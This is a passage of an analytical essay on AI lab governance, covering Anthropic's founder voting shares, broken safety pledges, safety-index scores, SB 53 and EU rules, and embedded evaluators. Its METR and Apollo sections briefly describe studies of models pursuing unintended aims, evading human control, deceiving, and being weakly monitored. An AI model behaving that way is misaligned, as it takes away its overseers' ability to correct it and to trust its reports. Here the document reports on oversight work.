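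The pledge was also narrow. As the blog post *The trust* points out, the dispute tested the specific terms the Pentagon wanted to remove, and Anthropic had never refused military work in general. The surveillance limit covered only Americans. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defense. Google's 2018 list ruled out more, although Google gave it up without any such threat.

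The same leaders therefore withdrew one pledge and kept another within three days. They thought pausing alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. But Anthropic could keep its own model out of the prohibited military uses whatever other labs did, and Amodei clearly felt strongly about those limits. Employees and many customers also supported the refusal, while a long pause would have had some downsides for them.

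The founders had no special votes in February 2026, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* first reported the plan to give them some that August. Their new voting majority therefore explains neither the refusal nor the weaker policy. In February they depended on a board split equally between directors chosen by the trust and by stockholders, and on investors who might have opposed them more strongly if the dispute had gone badly.

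### Slowing down together or alone

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* details the slowdown he had called for in September, though he opposes a general pause. It proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

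The prospectus is noticeably less bold. Mowshowitz's summary of it is that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators by itself, but that the rest of the pacing plan has to apply to the whole industry. He also reports that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its competitors if it does not manage this. He thinks the document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. (He was reading the October version, and Anthropic added text on AI safety in an amended filing soon afterward.)

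Amodei's essay and the prospectus do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can support a law that slows everyone while declining to slow down alone. Anthropic had already taken this position in its February policy. A company must also warn investors in its prospectus about anything that might hurt the business. But someone who had read only Amodei's essays might expect Anthropic to accept the proposed delay before any law required it, and nothing in the prospectus supports that expectation.

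Anthropic has also made commitments that would make slowing down alone more costly. It had agreed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, and reported an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). During a 60-day wait, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but it would still have to pay much of its computing bill. Some customers would leave if a competitor released a better model in the meantime. Anthropic would face these pressures however its shareholders voted.

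Waiting 60 days before letting a new model help build the next one would be a good test of the founders' priorities. Anthropic decides when its models may do this work, and investors can no longer replace the directors who make that decision. If the founders and the trust's directors agreed to wait, no shareholder vote could overrule them. Anthropic could publish the dates when a model was ready and when it began helping to build the next one, so outsiders could see whether the company had kept its word.

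### Arguments over the founders' new votes

Anthropic argues that without the Class F share, public investors might push it away from its purpose. The founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a draft prospectus quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. This resembles Shleifer and Summers's argument for entrenching people who can be trusted to keep expensive promises. In the founders' favor, they have worked on AI safety for years, and they refused the Pentagon when giving in would have been easier.

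Popular AI sees a benefit in protecting long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that a small group will keep making safety and access decisions that affect everyone who uses Claude. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) says the plan resembles one at the data company Palantir. Palantir's three founders hold special stock that can raise their votes to just under half of the total, however many shares the company issues. Anthropic's founders set their own share of the votes just above half.

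Anthropic has two checks that Palantir lacks. A separate trust chooses most of the board, and seven people have to share the founders' vote. But the trust may not give safety as much weight as people expect. Mowshowitz calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October its four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished and probably hard to intimidate, but none has spent a career on the risks of advanced AI. Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed in September, is better qualified to challenge a lab's technical claims.

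Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the structure. The founders' votes should relieve some of that pressure, because an activist fund like the ones at Danone and BP could not win even one board seat. The trust should also be safer from investors than it was under the reported 85% rule.

But investors are not known to have caused the one clear retreat in Anthropic's record. In February 2026 the founders and the board concluded that a promise to stop made little sense when competitors would carry on. The Class F share does not reduce the pressure from competitors, and it makes the founders more secure if they reach the same conclusion about another pledge. The trust's four directors could then refuse to approve the change, but only if the trustees have filled all four seats and the employees do not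 side with the founders.

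## Pledge-keeping compared across AI companies, and the checks that do not depend on owners

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause work on a dangerous model, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies. All four faced strong competitors, but they had very different forms of control when the promises weakened. Two founders controlled Google, one founder controlled Meta, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and a board chosen partly by investors and partly by a trust controlled Anthropic.

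That is only one kind of pledge. Other comparisons cover many promises at once, though they don't all measure whether companies kept them.

### What the scores measure

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and label AI-made images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, and the average was 53%.

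This comes fairly close to measuring kept promises, but a company scored only if its own documents showed that it had done something, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Some of them may have had excellent security and sensibly said little about it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

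Other points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made images and audio, many of them because they had no models that make either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that its encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's top score covers the year it dissolved the team it had promised a fifth of its computing power, a promise that was not on the White House's list.

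The commitments that companies signed in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. The official record, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits signatories to publishing a safety framework by February 2025 and to stopping work on a model if they cannot keep its risks acceptable. More companies joined later. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt but said regulation would have to accompany it.

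Days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. This is a demanding test, because a company could fail it by leaving out one element. The group's tracker mainly graded the quality of the written policies, since there was little evidence yet of whether companies followed them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses a much easier test and lists the companies that have published a framework at all. There are 12, including Microsoft and Amazon.

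For the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. They used 37 indicators in six areas, from test results to whistleblower policies, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each. No company got more than a C+. The index measures safety effort in general, so research can raise a company's grade and harms can lower it even if the company made no pledge about them.

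The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies publish, and only five of the nine answered its survey. It is also a campaigning organization. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another indicator grades a company's legal structure, which makes the index an awkward test of whether structure matters. (Leaving out the whole governance area would not change the order of the six companies from the index in the table below.)

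### Scores by form of control

The table adds Microsoft and Amazon, neither of which has a controlling shareholder, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, still owns just under a tenth of the company. The table also includes DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84% of it, according to press reports in early 2025.

| Company | Who had control when scored | White House commitments, end of 2024 | *AI Safety Index*, mid-2026 | Published framework |
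|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and a trust | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | 83.3% | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google | Two founders together | 76.7% | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Microsoft | Dispersed owners | 73.3% | Not graded | Yes |
| Amazon | Dispersed owners | 66.7% | Not graded | Yes |
| Meta | One founder | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| xAI | One founder | Did not sign | F (0.65) | Yes |
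| DeepSeek | One founder | Did not sign | F (0.47) | No |

Anthropic's founders got their voting majority only in November 2026, so neither score says anything about how the company behaves under it.

On the White House commitments, the form of ownership made almost no difference. Google and Meta, which their founders control, averaged 71.7%, and Microsoft and Amazon, which have dispersed owners, averaged 70.0%, a gap of less than one question out of 30. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, predicted a company's score much better than ownership did. The six signatories in the table are the forum's members, and they averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Outside the forum, Palantir, whose founders hold close to half of the votes, scored 36.7%, and five companies with dispersed owners (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce) averaged 40.7%.

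Founders look worse on the index. The three companies that one person controls average 0.81 on its scale, where a C is 2.0. Google scores 2.01, and the two labs with mission guardians average 2.47. But the index includes no lab with widely dispersed owners, so it cannot show that founders do worse than dispersed owners would. Mistral, a French start-up with several founders and many outside investors, came last with 0.33, so having both does not guarantee a better grade.

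### Why so few companies cannot show a cause

If the six graded companies in the table were ranked at random, the three with a single controller would take the bottom three places one time in 20. That is some evidence against luck as the explanation, but the companies also differ in many ways that could affect both their ownership and their grades.

The founders' values are probably the most important factor. The people who started OpenAI and Anthropic worried about AI from the beginning, so they set up unusual company structures. The companies might have earned the same grades with ordinary shares. Age matters too, because xAI and DeepSeek both date from 2023 and have had less time to build safety teams. The companies also sell different things. Meta built its reputation in AI by giving model weights away, so a promise to guard them suited its business poorly. Amazon earns much of its money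 by renting out computers, often to run other companies' models.

Changes in rank over time are a better guide than a single ranking, and they don't suggest that ownership explains a company's place. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, even though Zuckerberg controlled Meta and Musk controlled xAI throughout.

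The number of promises a company makes also distorts any count of broken pledges. Suppose one lab makes 20 safety promises and breaks four, while another makes two and keeps both. The second lab has a perfect record, but the first has kept 16 promises. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, so it has very few pledges to break. The same problem arose with the family firms in Ginglinger's review.

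A fairer study would start with promises that included a date or a number, estimate what a company would give up by keeping each one, and follow the promises for years. Nobody has published such a study of AI companies. Even that study would have perhaps eight companies to compare, and most of them watch and copy one another.

### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. Some laws do exist, however, and they apply regardless of who controls a company's votes.

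| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

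The main duties in the two state laws apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Future of Life Institute also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among those in force or about to take effect.

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general sue a lab that ignores its own published safety framework, where previously the lab risked embarrassment. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, and protects certain employees who report dangers. A founder cannot waive these requirements, even with every vote in the company.

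But the company still writes the framework. California's SB 53 lists subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, but sets no level of danger at which the company must stop. If the company makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. A company can also keep its boldest promises out of the framework that the law covers, as OpenAI did with its narrower framework.

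The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

The fines in both states are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which may well worry it more than the fine.

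The European rules give companies less discretion. A company must assess and reduce serious risks from its most powerful models whatever its framework promises, and the European Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The largest fine for Meta would be about $6 billion, based on its 2025 revenue. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but it must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does. Even companies that signed the code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though they must justify the decision to the Commission.

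### METR inside Anthropic

Regulators rely on AI labs for most of what they know about what happens inside them. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outsiders access. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require limited redactions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

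METR, an outside group, had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, and that METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a different danger, that a model might pursue aims its developers never intended. In August Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from this as low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that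 Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR published that review on 20 October, but had agreed to it before the new arrangement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The company deserves some credit for letting such blunt criticism appear. But the overall verdict was in its favor, so this doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the review had found its models too dangerous to use.

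METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence from inside the company. Anthropic had no veto over the report, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, which is more than most company safety reports tell them.

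METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. A lab has a strong reason to put off such a judgment, and outsiders could hardly have made it alone. But Anthropic, not METR, sets the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document under review, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Such updates can make a threshold clearer, stricter or looser.

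Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, a month before Anthropic published the terms. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

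The last objection is the strongest. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. The objection about independence is also fair, though METR's criticism in October was harsher than one would expect from a captured evaluator.

### OpenAI's narrower program

Altman made a similar promise on 12 September, saying that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organizations that would work inside the company. They can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

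The work is limited in time and subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

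NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

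Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the program fulfilled a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had promised to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz thought this plausible. If he is right, OpenAI has kept the vaguer promise but, at least for now, not the more specific one.

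Apollo did secure one valuable term, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least find out what the evaluators were not allowed to access.

### Where ownership still matters

These checks make ownership matter less when a controller wants to break a rule secretly, because an evaluator may notice, an employee can report it, and the attorney general can sue without winning a shareholder vote. The checks matter much less when the controller changes the rule openly.

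Fines also depend on ownership more than they seem to. Suppose a company can expect to pay a fine of *P* if it breaks a pledge. In the keep-or-break model, the controller bears only the share *a* of that fine, and so keeps the pledge when

*M* + *aP* > *aC* + *B*.

If keeping a pledge costs a company $10 billion and breaking it brings a $6 billion fine, a founder with 2% of the stock saves $200 million by breaking the pledge and loses $120 million through the fine. If being first to build a system is worth $1 billion to that founder, the fine makes very little difference to the decision. A hired chief executive with the same stake might be fired for costing the company $6 billion. The same law can therefore restrain a company with dispersed owners more than it restrains one whose founder has nearly all the votes but little of the stock.

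An order to withdraw a model does not have this weakness, because it takes away the prize and lowers *B* as well. Penalizing the controller personally would also avoid it, because other shareholders would not pay most of the penalty.

Evaluators have no such powers, so their findings matter only if somebody acts on them. METR's November assessment of Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR. If a similar report alarmed Microsoft's investors, they could vote out the directors, but Meta's investors could only sell their shares. Customers, employees and governments can put pressure on either company.

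Evaluators can also work inside a lab only if the people who control it agree. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have let them in, already had the two highest scores in the July index. Unless a law gives evaluators the right to enter and stay, the most careless companies are likely to be the last to admit them.
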